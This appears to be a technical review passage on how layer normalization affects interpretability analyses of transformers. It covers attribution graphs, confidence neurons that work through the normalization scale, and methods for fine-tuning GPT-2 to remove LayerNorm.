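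For finding backup heads, these refinements matter less than where the analyst takes the gradient. In the intact GPT-2 small, attribution patching found the backups with an AUC of 0.650, and GradDrop raised this only to 0.665. Computing the same scores after removing the Name Movers, then subtracting the intact scores, raised the AUC to 0.911 for plain attribution patching and 0.938 for GradDrop, close to the 0.941 from actual ablations. A gradient taken in the intact model measures the local slope, which is small for a backup that is nearly inactive there.

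### Attribution graphs with constant denominators

Some methods rely on constant scales throughout. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic graph a model's computation on a single prompt. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a famous athlete or a sport. For each prompt, they build a local replacement model that uses these features in place of the MLP neurons. It keeps the attention patterns and normalization denominators (the scales) from the original run and adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce, so its outputs match the original model's exactly.

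With those quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is a weight that the analyst finds with a backward pass, blocking the gradient through the attention patterns, the denominators and the MLP outputs. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before its activation function. This is the same bookkeeping as in DLA, extended from the logits to every feature in the model.

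An attribution graph with fixed denominators has the same limitation, because it omits influence that passes through the scale. For example, a feature might write a long vector in a direction that no later feature reads. In the real model, this vector raises the later scales and weakens the input to every later feature. In the graph, the feature has no outgoing edges, so the step that prunes unimportant nodes would delete it. Ameisen and colleagues say explicitly that their graphs also omit any influence that one feature has on others by changing attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

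Ameisen and colleagues tested the approach by making the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over further layers. The directions of the effects drifted apart gradually, but their sizes could differ wildly. They suspect that the missing denominators are the reason. This is plausible because a change that lengthens the stream in the original model also raises the next scale, which limits the effect, while nothing limits the growth in the replacement model. They did not report a run with denominators recomputed after each change, which would settle whether this explanation is right.

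The graphs rank effects more reliably than they predict their sizes. The influence of one feature on another, calculated over all paths in the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. An analyst can reasonably use a graph to choose which features to test, then measure their effects by ablating them in the original model, with the normalization scales recomputed instead of held fixed.

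### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Ablation | What to freeze | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model do without this component? | Zero if it will really be gone, otherwise mean or resample | Nothing | The conclusion changes with the type of ablation |
| Do later components compensate, apart from the final rescaling? | Mean or resample | The final scale | Zero-ablating the last MLP layer does not lower a logit by exactly its DLA |
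| How do later components respond to the missing information alone? | Mean or resample | Every scale, but not the mean | An intact replay changes the logits, or some scale ratios are far from 1 |
| How is this logit made up? | None; calculate DLA | The final scale | The contributions and the constant do not add up to the logit |
| Which of many activations are worth testing? | None; estimate patches from gradients | The scales, if the patches are large | Estimates disagree with real patches on a sample |

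## Recognizing components that work by changing the scale

A few neurons work mostly by changing the normalization scale. Freezing the scales during a run makes these neurons look useless, because it treats every change in scale as interference.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small have unusually long output weights but hardly change any logit relative to the others. Weight decay discourages long weights, so these neurons must do something useful. Katz and Belinkov noticed them in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because they seemed to control the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when many tokens share the probability. Baroni and colleagues also call them confidence neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked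 out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector $w$, its output weights, to the stream. To find candidates, Stolfo and colleagues compare $w$ with every row of the unembedding and calculate how much the cosines vary across the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{W_U[t]\cdot w}{|W_U[t]|\,|w|}\right)$$

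A low value means that the neuron pushes all the logits by roughly the same amount, which softmax cancels.

A long vector can have so little effect because the unembedding almost ignores some directions, even though GPT-2 small's has enough outputs to preserve everything in the stream (it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits). A singular value decomposition splits the stream into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered from the one the unembedding stretches most to the one it stretches least. Stolfo and colleagues found that the strength drops to nearly zero around the 755th direction. The remaining dozen or so form an effective null space, and the confidence neurons write almost exclusively into it. Their output lengthens the stream while adding almost nothing directly to any logit, so the final scale rises and all the logits shrink.

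Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and a confidence neuron raises the final scale by 25 percent, which multiplies the logits by 0.8.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability before | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Logit after | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Probability after | 80.5% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

The ranking stays the same, but the model assigns A a lower probability. Engineers do the same thing in temperature scaling, which *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way to calibrate a trained model by dividing all its logits by one number. A neuron, however, can change the divisor for every token.

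The flattening works as a hedge. The training loss is the negative log probability of the correct token. Flattening raises the loss by 0.07 if A is correct, from 0.14 to 0.22, and lowers it by 0.73 if C is correct, from 4.14 to 3.42. If the answer is always one of these two, flattening lowers the average loss when C is correct more than about 9 percent of the time.

To raise the scale by 25 percent, a vector at right angles to the stream would have to be three quarters as long as the stream. One a fifth as long raises the scale by only 2 percent. A neuron can raise the scale more efficiently by writing along content that is already in the null space. If the stream has length 100 and the neuron's output has length 20 and a cosine of 0.3 with the stream, the new length is about 108. With a cosine of −0.3, the new length is about 96, so a neuron of this kind can also make the model more confident.

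### The effect with the scale free and frozen

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the loss on each token, first with the final scale free to change and then with it frozen at its clean value. They call the frozen result the neuron's "direct effect", so their term, like Rushing and Nanda's, corresponds to DLA. For a last-layer neuron, freezing that one scale removes the whole indirect route. The score is

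$$\text{share due to the scale}=1-\frac{\text{average effect with the scale frozen}}{\text{average effect with the scale free}}$$

One experiment compared six confidence neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same model, using 25,600 tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. Freezing the scale did not significantly change the effect of the random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the confidence neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

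The share was around 80 percent in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of these neurons' effect seems to reach the logits without passing through the scale. The type of normalization does not explain the difference, since each group includes models with LayerNorm and models with RMSNorm. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training are responsible. They found that a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than one trained without it, which may help confidence neurons form.

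The score is not a true share, however, because the direct effect and the scale's effect can oppose each other. If a neuron's direct output lowers the loss on a token by 0.06 while its effect on the scale raises it by 0.10, the free effect is 0.04 in magnitude and the frozen effect is 0.06. The score is then −50 percent, even though the scale had the larger effect. So a low score doesn't rule out that a neuron works through the scale, though a high score is good evidence that it does.

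The strongest case is neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small (layer 11, number 2378). Stolfo and colleagues reset its activation to the average whenever it exceeded the average. The results fit the pattern expected of a hedge, because the neuron slightly raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

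The neuron is especially important in repeated text, where a model can become very sure of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages and repeated each one. During the repetition, limiting the neuron's activation to its average from the first pass cut the output's entropy by up to 70 percent. Limiting two other confidence neurons in the same way slightly raised the entropy. The neuron's activation during repetition depends at least partly on induction heads. Forcing one of them, L5H1, to attend only to the first token of the text significantly reduced the activation, and doing the same to two more induction heads brought it close to its level on the first pass.

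This suggests that rescaling can be more than a side effect of ablation. If removing L5H1 reduces the neuron's activation, the final scale should fall and the surviving logits should grow. Rushing and Nanda's accounting would attribute that growth to normalization rather than to the MLP layers, because the neuron's DLA is close to zero with or without the head. But the growth would be caused by a later component's response to the ablation, and freezing the final scale to look for such responses would remove it.

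### The same neurons without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues checked the mechanism in models that have no scale to change. They ranked the last-layer neurons of GPT-2 Medium by the length of their output weights divided by LogitVar. The same three neurons, 1083, 1108 and 3144, ranked highest in the original model, an ordinarily fine-tuned copy and the LN-free version. They then mean-ablated each neuron on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile.

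In the original model, ablating any of the three neurons raised the loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. The effect was much smaller in the fine-tuned copy that kept LayerNorm and absent in the LN-free model. Ablating all three together in the original lowered the entropy by over 3 percent but changed the average loss by only 0.1 percent. We would expect this of a hedge, which usually raises the loss a little and occasionally lowers it a lot, so the effects partly cancel in the average.

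Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons, so comparing the original model with the LN-free model exaggerates the effect of removing LayerNorm. The fair comparison is between the two fine-tuned models, with and without LayerNorm, where the neurons' effect is smaller to begin with. Baroni and colleagues think their fine-tuning settings probably caused the weakening. They also found that the null space had shrunk slightly in both fine-tuned models, which may have made the neurons less effective.

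The result for the LN-free model is less surprising than it looks, because a vector in the null space can't affect the logits when the divisor is constant. The experiment mainly confirms that these neurons have no other important route to the output. Mean ablation would also show no effect if a neuron's activation had stopped varying.

GPT-2 XL was an exception. Baroni and colleagues write that ablating its first three confidence neurons made confidence increase "rather than decrease", but the fall in entropy in GPT-2 Medium was also an increase in confidence. They probably mean that entropy rose in GPT-2 XL. If so, the neurons may be shortening the stream by opposing what is already in the null space, or they may be changing the logits directly. Repeating the ablation with the scale frozen would distinguish these explanations.

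### Confidence neurons in newer models

Later studies have looked for the same neurons in more recent models, usually without repeating the frozen-scale test. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) selected neurons with low LogitVar and a large part of their output weights in the null space, and found them in Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the output weights of these neurons had a smaller norm than those of other neurons, so a search that required a large norm would have missed them.

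The models received prompts that contradicted what they had learned, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". After mean ablation of its 12 selected neurons, Phi-1.5 changed this answer from "English" to "Japanese". Such changes were rare. Phi-1.5 switched to the prompt's answer on 2.5 percent of the prompts where it had given neither that answer nor the learned one, compared with 0.3 percent after ablation of random sets of neurons. For Llama-3-8B, the figure was 6.2 percent.

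Rescaling can't have caused these switches, because the models always gave the top-ranked token and rescaling preserves the ranking. LayerNorm's bias could change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first in Phi-1.5 or Pythia, but Llama-3-8B's normalization has no bias. So the selected neurons must also change some logits directly. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons inhibit copying from the prompt. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't show that the neurons do this by changing the scale.

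*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions from supplied documents. Mean-ablating 30 neurons with a low LogitVar consistently lowered output entropy in three models, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed it very little. Ablating the five strongest induction heads reduced the activity of the low-LogitVar neurons, as in GPT-2 small. But it also made the models less confident overall, so the neurons offset only part of the confidence that copying provides. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that because of this offset, a correct answer copied from a document can still look uncertain, which makes entropy a poor warning sign of false answers.

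*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) investigates whether confidence neurons explain why models become more or less confident after post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It finds largely the same neurons before and after, with similar weights, and concludes that they can't explain the change. This conclusion is too strong, because similar weights don't guarantee a similar effect. The neurons in Baroni and colleagues' LN-free model also kept their characteristic weights, even though ablating them no longer had any effect. A neuron with unchanged output weights could also be active on different tokens after post-training.

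Weaker evidence suggests that the length of the stream tracks uncertainty more generally. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.52 to 0.67 between the length of hidden states and the entropy of the final output. A larger scale would produce this correlation, but so would difficult text if it both lengthened the stream and made the output uncertain.

### Counting evidence with the scale

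Components other than confidence neurons may also use the scale. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained transformers with 4,051 parameters to predict groups of three tokens. One token in each group stands for a hidden cause with two possible values, and the other two stand for its effects, which usually match it. If each effect matches the cause 80 percent of the time, seeing one effect makes the matching cause 80 percent likely, and seeing two that agree makes it 94 percent likely. The model should favour the same value in both cases, but with twice the log-odds in the second.

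Mohammadpour and Franke find that the stream represents which value the evidence favours. They also find that the models use the final LayerNorm to track how many tokens they have processed and to convert this representation into an approximately correct probability. Freezing the scale would hide part of that calculation. However, the stream in these models has only 16 numbers, so a single component's output can change the stream's norm much more easily than in a large language model.

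### Finding such components

An analyst can search for components of this kind in three steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Measure how long the component's output is relative to the stream on real text. This is better than measuring the weights alone, which would have missed the neurons in Llama-3-8B.
2. Calculate its DLA on the whole vocabulary, with the logits centered. A small DLA on one token is not enough, because the component may be moving others.
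3. Ablate it with the final scale free and again with it frozen, and compare the changes in entropy and in the loss on each token. The effect should largely vanish in the frozen run.

Repeating the measurements on random components from the same layer shows how large a difference to expect by chance. A change in entropy alone does not show that a component works by changing the scale. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which change the model's confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. Because these neurons act on the logits directly, most of their effect should remain when the scale is frozen.

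Mean ablation can't detect the effect of a component that always writes the same long vector, because replacing the output with its average changes nothing. Zero ablation reveals this constant contribution, which raises the scale on every token.

The search is most reliable in the last MLP layer. Outputs from earlier layers also feed into later components, which may use a direction that the unembedding ignores. For an earlier component, the analyst should therefore hold all later outputs at their clean values in both runs. This leaves out any effect the component has by activating a confidence neuron, as L5H1 does.

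## Removing normalization from GPT-2 by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change GPT-2 so that each normalization layer divides by one constant on all text. Removing a component then can't rescale the others, because no divisor depends on it. Making this change abruptly breaks a trained GPT-2, but a little extra training allows it to adapt. Freezing the scales also prevents the rescaling, but an analyst has to record them again for every text, and ablating a component while they are frozen gives later layers vectors of lengths that never occurred in training.

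### The first removal, on GPT-2 small

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, started from the observation that the scale at a given layer does not vary much between texts, except at the first token of a text and the end-of-text token (a marker that separates documents), where it tends to be much larger. For all other tokens, the average scale is close to the true one, so dividing by the average should do little harm.

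Replacing all the scales in GPT-2 small with averages at once broke the model, and further training did not repair it. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. Small errors at one layer presumably compound over the next.

Heimersheim therefore removed the layers a few at a time. The loss jumped after each removal, and training on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web dataset that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, brought it back down before the next removal. The constants came from only 16 prompts, but they did not have to be exact, because training can correct a poor constant by adjusting the learned weights $\gamma$, which multiply the same vector that the constant divides.

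Two refinements made the process stable. An attention layer normally uses one normalized copy of the stream for its queries, keys and values. Heimersheim split this into two normalizations of the same input, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, and removed the value normalization later because it was more sensitive. The difference in sensitivity is probably because attention weights add up to 1 however long the queries and keys are, which limits the effect of a wrong constant. But a value vector that is twice as long as it should be makes the head's output too long as well.

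Heimersheim also gave the first position its own constant at every layer, calculated from first tokens only, because the ordinary constant would make the vector passed to the next layer nearly ten times too long. The value path used this larger constant for end-of-text tokens as well. There is no strong reason why the average for first tokens should suit end-of-text tokens, but removing normalization from the value path only worked with this special case. These exceptions eventually had to be removed too, because a model that switches constants still treats some tokens differently.

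One run followed this schedule:

| Training step | Change |
|---|---|
| 50 | Remove the normalization before all twelve MLP layers |
| 100–320 | Remove it from the queries and keys, one layer every 20 steps |
| 350 | Remove it from the values in all layers |
| 400 | Remove the final normalization |
| 500 | Drop the special constant for end-of-text tokens |
| 700 | Drop the special constant for the first position |
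| 1,000 | Stop |

Each step used 491,520 tokens. A run of this length took about two hours on one A100 GPU, a data-centre processor.

After fine-tuning, GPT-2 small without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.014 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.989 for a model fine-tuned for 1,000 steps with every LayerNorm in place. The difference of 0.025 means that the model without LayerNorm gives the correct token about 2.5 percent less probability on (geometric) average. Both models had a lower loss than the original GPT-2 small, at 3.095, because the original had never been trained on OpenWebText itself.

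Heimersheim tried four other schedules. The fastest removed the normalization from every attention and MLP layer at step 50, and its loss never recovered below 3.1. The most gradual made each removal at a different step, avoided large loss spikes, and ended at 3.006. The lowest loss, 3.000, came from a 1,200-step run with a decaying learning rate. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm under the same conditions gave 2.966, so the gap was 0.034, slightly wider than for the 1,000-step run. On The Pile, the gap for the 1,200-step run was 0.05. This is roughly equivalent to reducing GPT-2 small from 117 million parameters to 93 million, according to an estimate from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its loss.

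The order of removal also mattered. The first removal usually caused a large jump in the loss, whichever layer it affected, while the effects of later ones were sometimes barely visible. In a trial that started with the final normalization, the loss rose very high and was still 3.138 after 400 more steps. That trial also skipped the initial fine-tuning with all layers active, so the order may not be the only cause. Removing normalization from the MLP layers last to first instead of first to last made little difference to the final result. These results suggest that the model makes one main adjustment to the loss of normalization, and that most of the remaining removals depend on it.

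After the last removal, every former normalization layer is a fixed linear map that an analyst can fold into the next matrix. The released model also runs in standard GPT-2 code because the constant $\epsilon$ in its LayerNorm formula is set to $10^{12}$. The square root in the denominator is then almost exactly $10^6$ whatever the stream contains, and weights $\gamma$ that are a million times larger cancel the division. An analysis library that resets $\epsilon$ to its usual tiny value would silently switch normalization back on.

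### A protocol for larger models

Baroni and colleagues, a team that included Heimersheim, extended the removal to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. They replace each LayerNorm by a layer that they call FakeLN:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(r)=\gamma\odot\frac{r-\mu}{\bar S}+\beta,\qquad \bar S=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_{b,t}$$

Here $S_{b,t}$ is the ordinary scale at position $t$ of text $b$, and $\bar S$ is its average over a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each. This differs from LayerNorm only in using $\bar S$ instead of $S$.

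The earlier procedure fixed the constants in advance, but fine-tuning changes the scales, and so does every removal in an earlier layer. If the average scale at some layer has drifted from 10 to 8 by the time its normalization is removed, dividing by 10 immediately makes the layer's output 20 percent too small. Baroni and colleagues instead recompute the average on every batch and fix it only when they remove the normalization, so that the removal changes the output as little as possible.

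They also needed a better way to deal with the first position. Baroni and colleagues found a bug in the original method, which had not applied the special constant there correctly. Fixing the bug made the removals smoother, but dropping the special constant at the end then almost always caused a spike in the loss from which the model did not recover. The final schedule has no such stage. All tokens share one constant from the start, and an auxiliary term in the training loss teaches the model to give them similar scales:

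$$L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t}\big(S_{b,t}-\hat S\big)^2$$

The scales in this formula are those at the final normalization, which every position's residual stream passes through. The target $\hat S$ is their average over all positions except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The excluded tokens don't affect the target, but the penalty still applies when their scales differ from it.

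Suppose a text has five tokens with scales of 20, 10, 11, 9 and 10. The target is the average of the last four, 10. The squared deviations are 100, 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 20.4. With the weight the team used for GPT-2 small, $\lambda=0.1$, the auxiliary loss is 2.04. The first token contributes 98 percent of it, so training mainly pushes that token's scale toward the others. In the actual runs, the auxiliary loss fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning.

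The removals follow the same order in all four models. The normalizations before the MLP layers go first, from the first layer to the last, followed by those for the queries and keys, those for the values, and the final normalization. GPT-2 small has 25 normalization layers, but the twelve in front of attention layers each count twice, so there are 37 removals:

| Steps | What happens in GPT-2 small |
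|---|---|
| 0–19 | Fine-tuning with all normalization active |
| 20–42 | MLP layers, one every 2 steps |
| 44–66 | Queries and keys, one layer every 2 steps |
| 68–101 | Values, one layer every 3 steps |
| 104 | Final normalization |
| 105–300 | Fine-tuning without normalization |

All 37 removals take place within 84 steps. The removals for the values are spaced more widely because the values are more sensitive. Some experimental runs removed the normalization from all MLP layers at once, or from all queries and keys at once, without harm, but the values always needed gaps between removals.

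### Costs and losses

Baroni and colleagues compared each LN-free model with a copy they fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table gives losses on held-out text from OpenWebText. Token counts are steps multiplied by tokens per step, which ranged from 516,096 to 524,288.

| GPT-2 model | Steps | Tokens | GPU hours, with LN / LN-free | Original loss | Fine-tuned with LN | LN-free | Cost of removal |
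|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 157 million | 1 / 1.5 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 500 | 259 million | 2.5 / 3.5 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 600 | 310 million | 6.5 / 8 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 800 | 413 million | 14 / 26 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

For GPT-2 small, this protocol uses about a third as many tokens as Heimersheim's 1,000-step run, but its gap is more than twice as large. The comparison is rough because the evaluation texts differ slightly. Anyone who only needs a good LN-free GPT-2 small may still prefer the slower schedule, which takes very little compute at this size.

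Baroni and colleagues also tested the models on the Pile, which was not used for fine-tuning, after filtering out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.065 for Small, 0.063 for Medium, 0.009 for Large and 0.017 for XL. The published gaps are wider, from about 0.03 to 0.10, because they compare the LN-free models with the best alternative, which on this text was always the original GPT-2, and so include the harm done by fine-tuning on OpenWebText itself. The published gaps are the right figures for deciding whether to replace the original with the LN-free model, but they overstate the effect of removing LayerNorm. On the unfiltered text, the LN-free XL model had an average loss of 130, because three of the 10,000 sequences produced enormous losses.

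The number of tokens grew by a factor of 2.6 from Small to XL, while the number of parameters grew twelvefold. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows more slowly than the model and that removal from larger models looks feasible. The factor of 2.6 partly reflects when they stopped training, since the small model trained for another 196 steps after its last removal and the XL model for only 78. Up to the last removal, the XL model had used about 373 million tokens and the small one about 55 million, a nearly sevenfold increase that is still smaller than the growth in parameters. The increase may also depend more on depth than on size, since XL has four times as many layers to convert and the schedule leaves about twice as many steps between them.

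GPU hours for the LN-free models rose about 17-fold, faster than the amount of data, as one would expect, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. Baroni and colleagues write that compute appears to grow exponentially with the number of parameters, but warn that they lack the data for a scaling law. A 17-fold rise is not far from proportional for a model twelve times larger. However, the two larger models ran on GPUs with more memory than the two smaller ones, so the hours aren't strictly comparable.

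### How the process fails

Training is least stable when only some of the normalization has been removed. The largest loss spikes occurred at the start, when normalization was removed from the MLP layers. Most spikes subsided, but on some inputs the loss rose so much that the run failed.

The most common cause of failure was exploding gradients, usually while LayerNorm was being removed from the value path. Sometimes the gradients grew over several steps, and sometimes a single step ruined the model. Baroni and colleagues believe that both kinds of failure come from a mismatch between the frozen constant and the actual scale. This is mathematically plausible because LayerNorm prevents a residual stream vector with too large a norm from producing outputs that are also too large. Without it, an excess in one layer carries into the next layer's input and can keep growing through a deep model.

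The original procedure worked on the smaller GPT-2 models, but the gradients exploded in Large and XL, possibly because those models are deeper. Recomputing the averages helped, but a large model leaves little GPU memory free, so each pass can process only a few texts, and an unusual batch gives an unrepresentative average. Baroni and colleagues first averaged over a sliding window of recent values. They then switched to an exponential moving average, which updates the old estimate a little with each new batch, and this solved the problem. The larger models still required a lower learning rate, a smaller weight on the auxiliary loss and a lot of expensive trial and error. The team often had to return to a saved checkpoint after a failure.

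The gap between the LN-free models and those with LayerNorm stayed roughly constant with longer training, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. They suggest that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit that fine-tuning can't replace. Heimersheim's results fit this, since the runs of 1,000, 1,200 and 2,450 steps all ended between 0.025 and 0.034 above a comparable model with LayerNorm. But this benefit can't explain why the gap for GPT-2 small was 0.067 under one protocol and 0.025 under another. Part of the gap must come from the way the layers were removed, so a different method might reduce it.

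### Fading out all layers together

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove the layers simultaneously but gradually. Each layer computes a mixture of LayerNorm and a fixed linear map:

$$\beta+\tau\,\gamma\odot\frac{r-\mu}{S}+(1-\tau)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot(r-\mu)$$

The gate $\tau$ has the same value in every layer. It starts at 1, which gives ordinary LayerNorm, and declines smoothly to 0, which leaves only the linear map. The constant $c$ serves as $1/\bar S$, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a copy of the learned weights that training can adjust separately. For GPT-2 small, the gate falls from 1 to 0 between steps 25 and 100 of a 300-step run.

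They choose $c$ so that the two branches agree as closely as possible, in the least-squares sense, when the gate starts to move. If the learned weights are all equal, this works out as

$$c=\frac{\text{average of }S}{\text{average of }S^2}$$

For the five scales in the earlier example, the average is 12 and the average square is 160.4, so the layer divides by 160.4 / 12, or about 13.4, rather than by 12. Squaring gives the long first token more influence, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid large errors, because the longest vectors before the division also produce the largest errors after it.

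Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final normalization is harder to remove than the others. With it in place, scaling up the residual stream doesn't change the logits, so it can't reduce the loss. Without it, the logits grow in proportion to the stream. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the first is correct. Doubling the stream changes the logits to 8, 4 and 0, which raises the probability of the correct token from 87 to 98 percent and cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02. Whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, training can therefore reduce the loss just by scaling up the stream. The logits did grow rapidly in small models without a final normalization.

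Their remedy is another auxiliary loss. It resembles the one that Baroni and colleagues use, but its target is fixed at the average scale recorded before the fading begins. The older loss only compares positions with each other, so if the scale doubled everywhere, it would still be zero for a text whose positions all match. The new loss would penalize the doubling.

Kanavalau and colleagues tested two versions on GPT-2, one that keeps the final normalization and one that removes it. They reused the hyperparameters and the number of steps from the earlier work. The table gives losses on OpenWebText.

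| GPT-2 model | Fine-tuned with LN | Baroni and colleagues, LN-free | Faded, final LN kept | Faded, LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Neither way of making an LN-free model is clearly better. Fading gives a lower loss for Small and Large, and removal in sequence gives a lower loss for Medium and XL. These are single runs, so a difference of 0.01 may be chance. But the faded Large model matches the one with LayerNorm, which is further evidence that the gap is not an inevitable result of removing normalization. On the unfiltered Pile, the faded XL model had a loss of 2.65 instead of 130, so the enormous losses on a few sequences aren't inevitable either.

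Keeping the final normalization makes sense when the goal is speed, because it is only one layer and it makes training more stable. Removing only the internal normalizations let a 30-million-parameter model generate text 15 to 18 percent faster. But only the fully LN-free versions remove the coupling that makes it hard to isolate a component's contribution. If the final normalization stays, removing a component still changes the final scale, so DLA and DE still disagree.

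### Models other than GPT-2

Among existing language models, published work appears to have removed normalization only from GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues began to adapt their code to Pythia but ran out of time. They expect other model families to need only modest code changes, plus new hyperparameters for each model size. Larger models would also need training across several GPUs. Finding the hyperparameters could be the main difficulty, given how much tuning GPT-2 XL needed.

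Baroni, Khara and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims. In the 2025 preprint, they concluded from the GPT-2 results that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they say only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance "in these models". Their conference slides list removal beyond GPT-2 XL, and from Pythia, as an open question. The evidence supports only the narrower claim. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, and newer model families also differ from it in other ways. Most of them use RMSNorm, for example, though the replacement itself would be even simpler there because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean.

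The closest case to a newer model is a variant of GPT-2 small that Somani (2026) trained from scratch in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. Somani wanted to use a solver program to prove statements about parts of the model, and solvers handle piecewise-linear functions much better than square roots and divisions. The variant therefore uses two piecewise-linear functions, sparsemax in place of softmax in its attention layers and LeakyReLU in its MLP layers. Removing all 25 LayerNorms took 5,000 steps and about 1.3 billion tokens, and raised the loss on OpenWebText from 3.197 to 3.206.

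The increase of 0.009 is smaller than any that Baroni and colleagues found on OpenWebText with the GPT-2 models, but the comparison is not quite fair. Somani measured it against the model before those 5,000 steps, rather than against a copy trained equally long with LayerNorm. Such a copy might have improved, which would have widened the gap. It would probably have improved less than GPT-2 does with the same training, because the variant had been trained on OpenWebText from the start. The run at least shows that removing LayerNorm doesn't depend on the particular weights OpenAI released, or on softmax and GELU.

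Kanavalau and colleagues also removed normalization gradually during the original training of small models (1 to 30 million parameters) on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. These models used RMSNorm and other features of newer architectures. The researchers kept normalization fully active for the first 5 percent of training, then reduced it to zero. The fully norm-free models ended with losses 0.8 to 1.8 percent higher than models that kept normalization, excluding one 9-million-parameter run that went badly wrong. Normalization may therefore matter most early in training, though models this small can't establish that for large ones.

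### Avoiding normalization from the start

Transformers can also be trained without normalization. Nabeshima's *TinyModel* (2024), which has four layers and 44 million parameters, was trained this way on TinyStories. It suits simple interpretability experiments, but Baroni and colleagues expect this approach to work only for small models.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace each normalization layer by Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

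$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so it limits extreme values much as normalization does. The learned parameter $\alpha$ does not depend on the text. In LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, the final loss with DyT was within 0.01 of that with RMSNorm. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a related function, Derf, outperforms both DyT and normalization. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives another function, DyISRU, whose effect on outliers is closer to that of normalization than DyT's is.

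All these functions act on each entry of the stream separately, so a change to one entry does not affect the others. *SCALAR* (2025) uses DyT in small language models because this separation simplifies the derivatives of an MLP layer. But components still interact within an entry. Suppose two components each add 1 to $\alpha x$. The output is tanh(2), or 0.96, with both components and tanh(1), or 0.76, with only one. Removing either therefore lowers the output by only 0.20, less than half of the 0.48 that an equal split would give each component. An analyst would again see self-repair, even though no other component had responded and there was no shared divisor.

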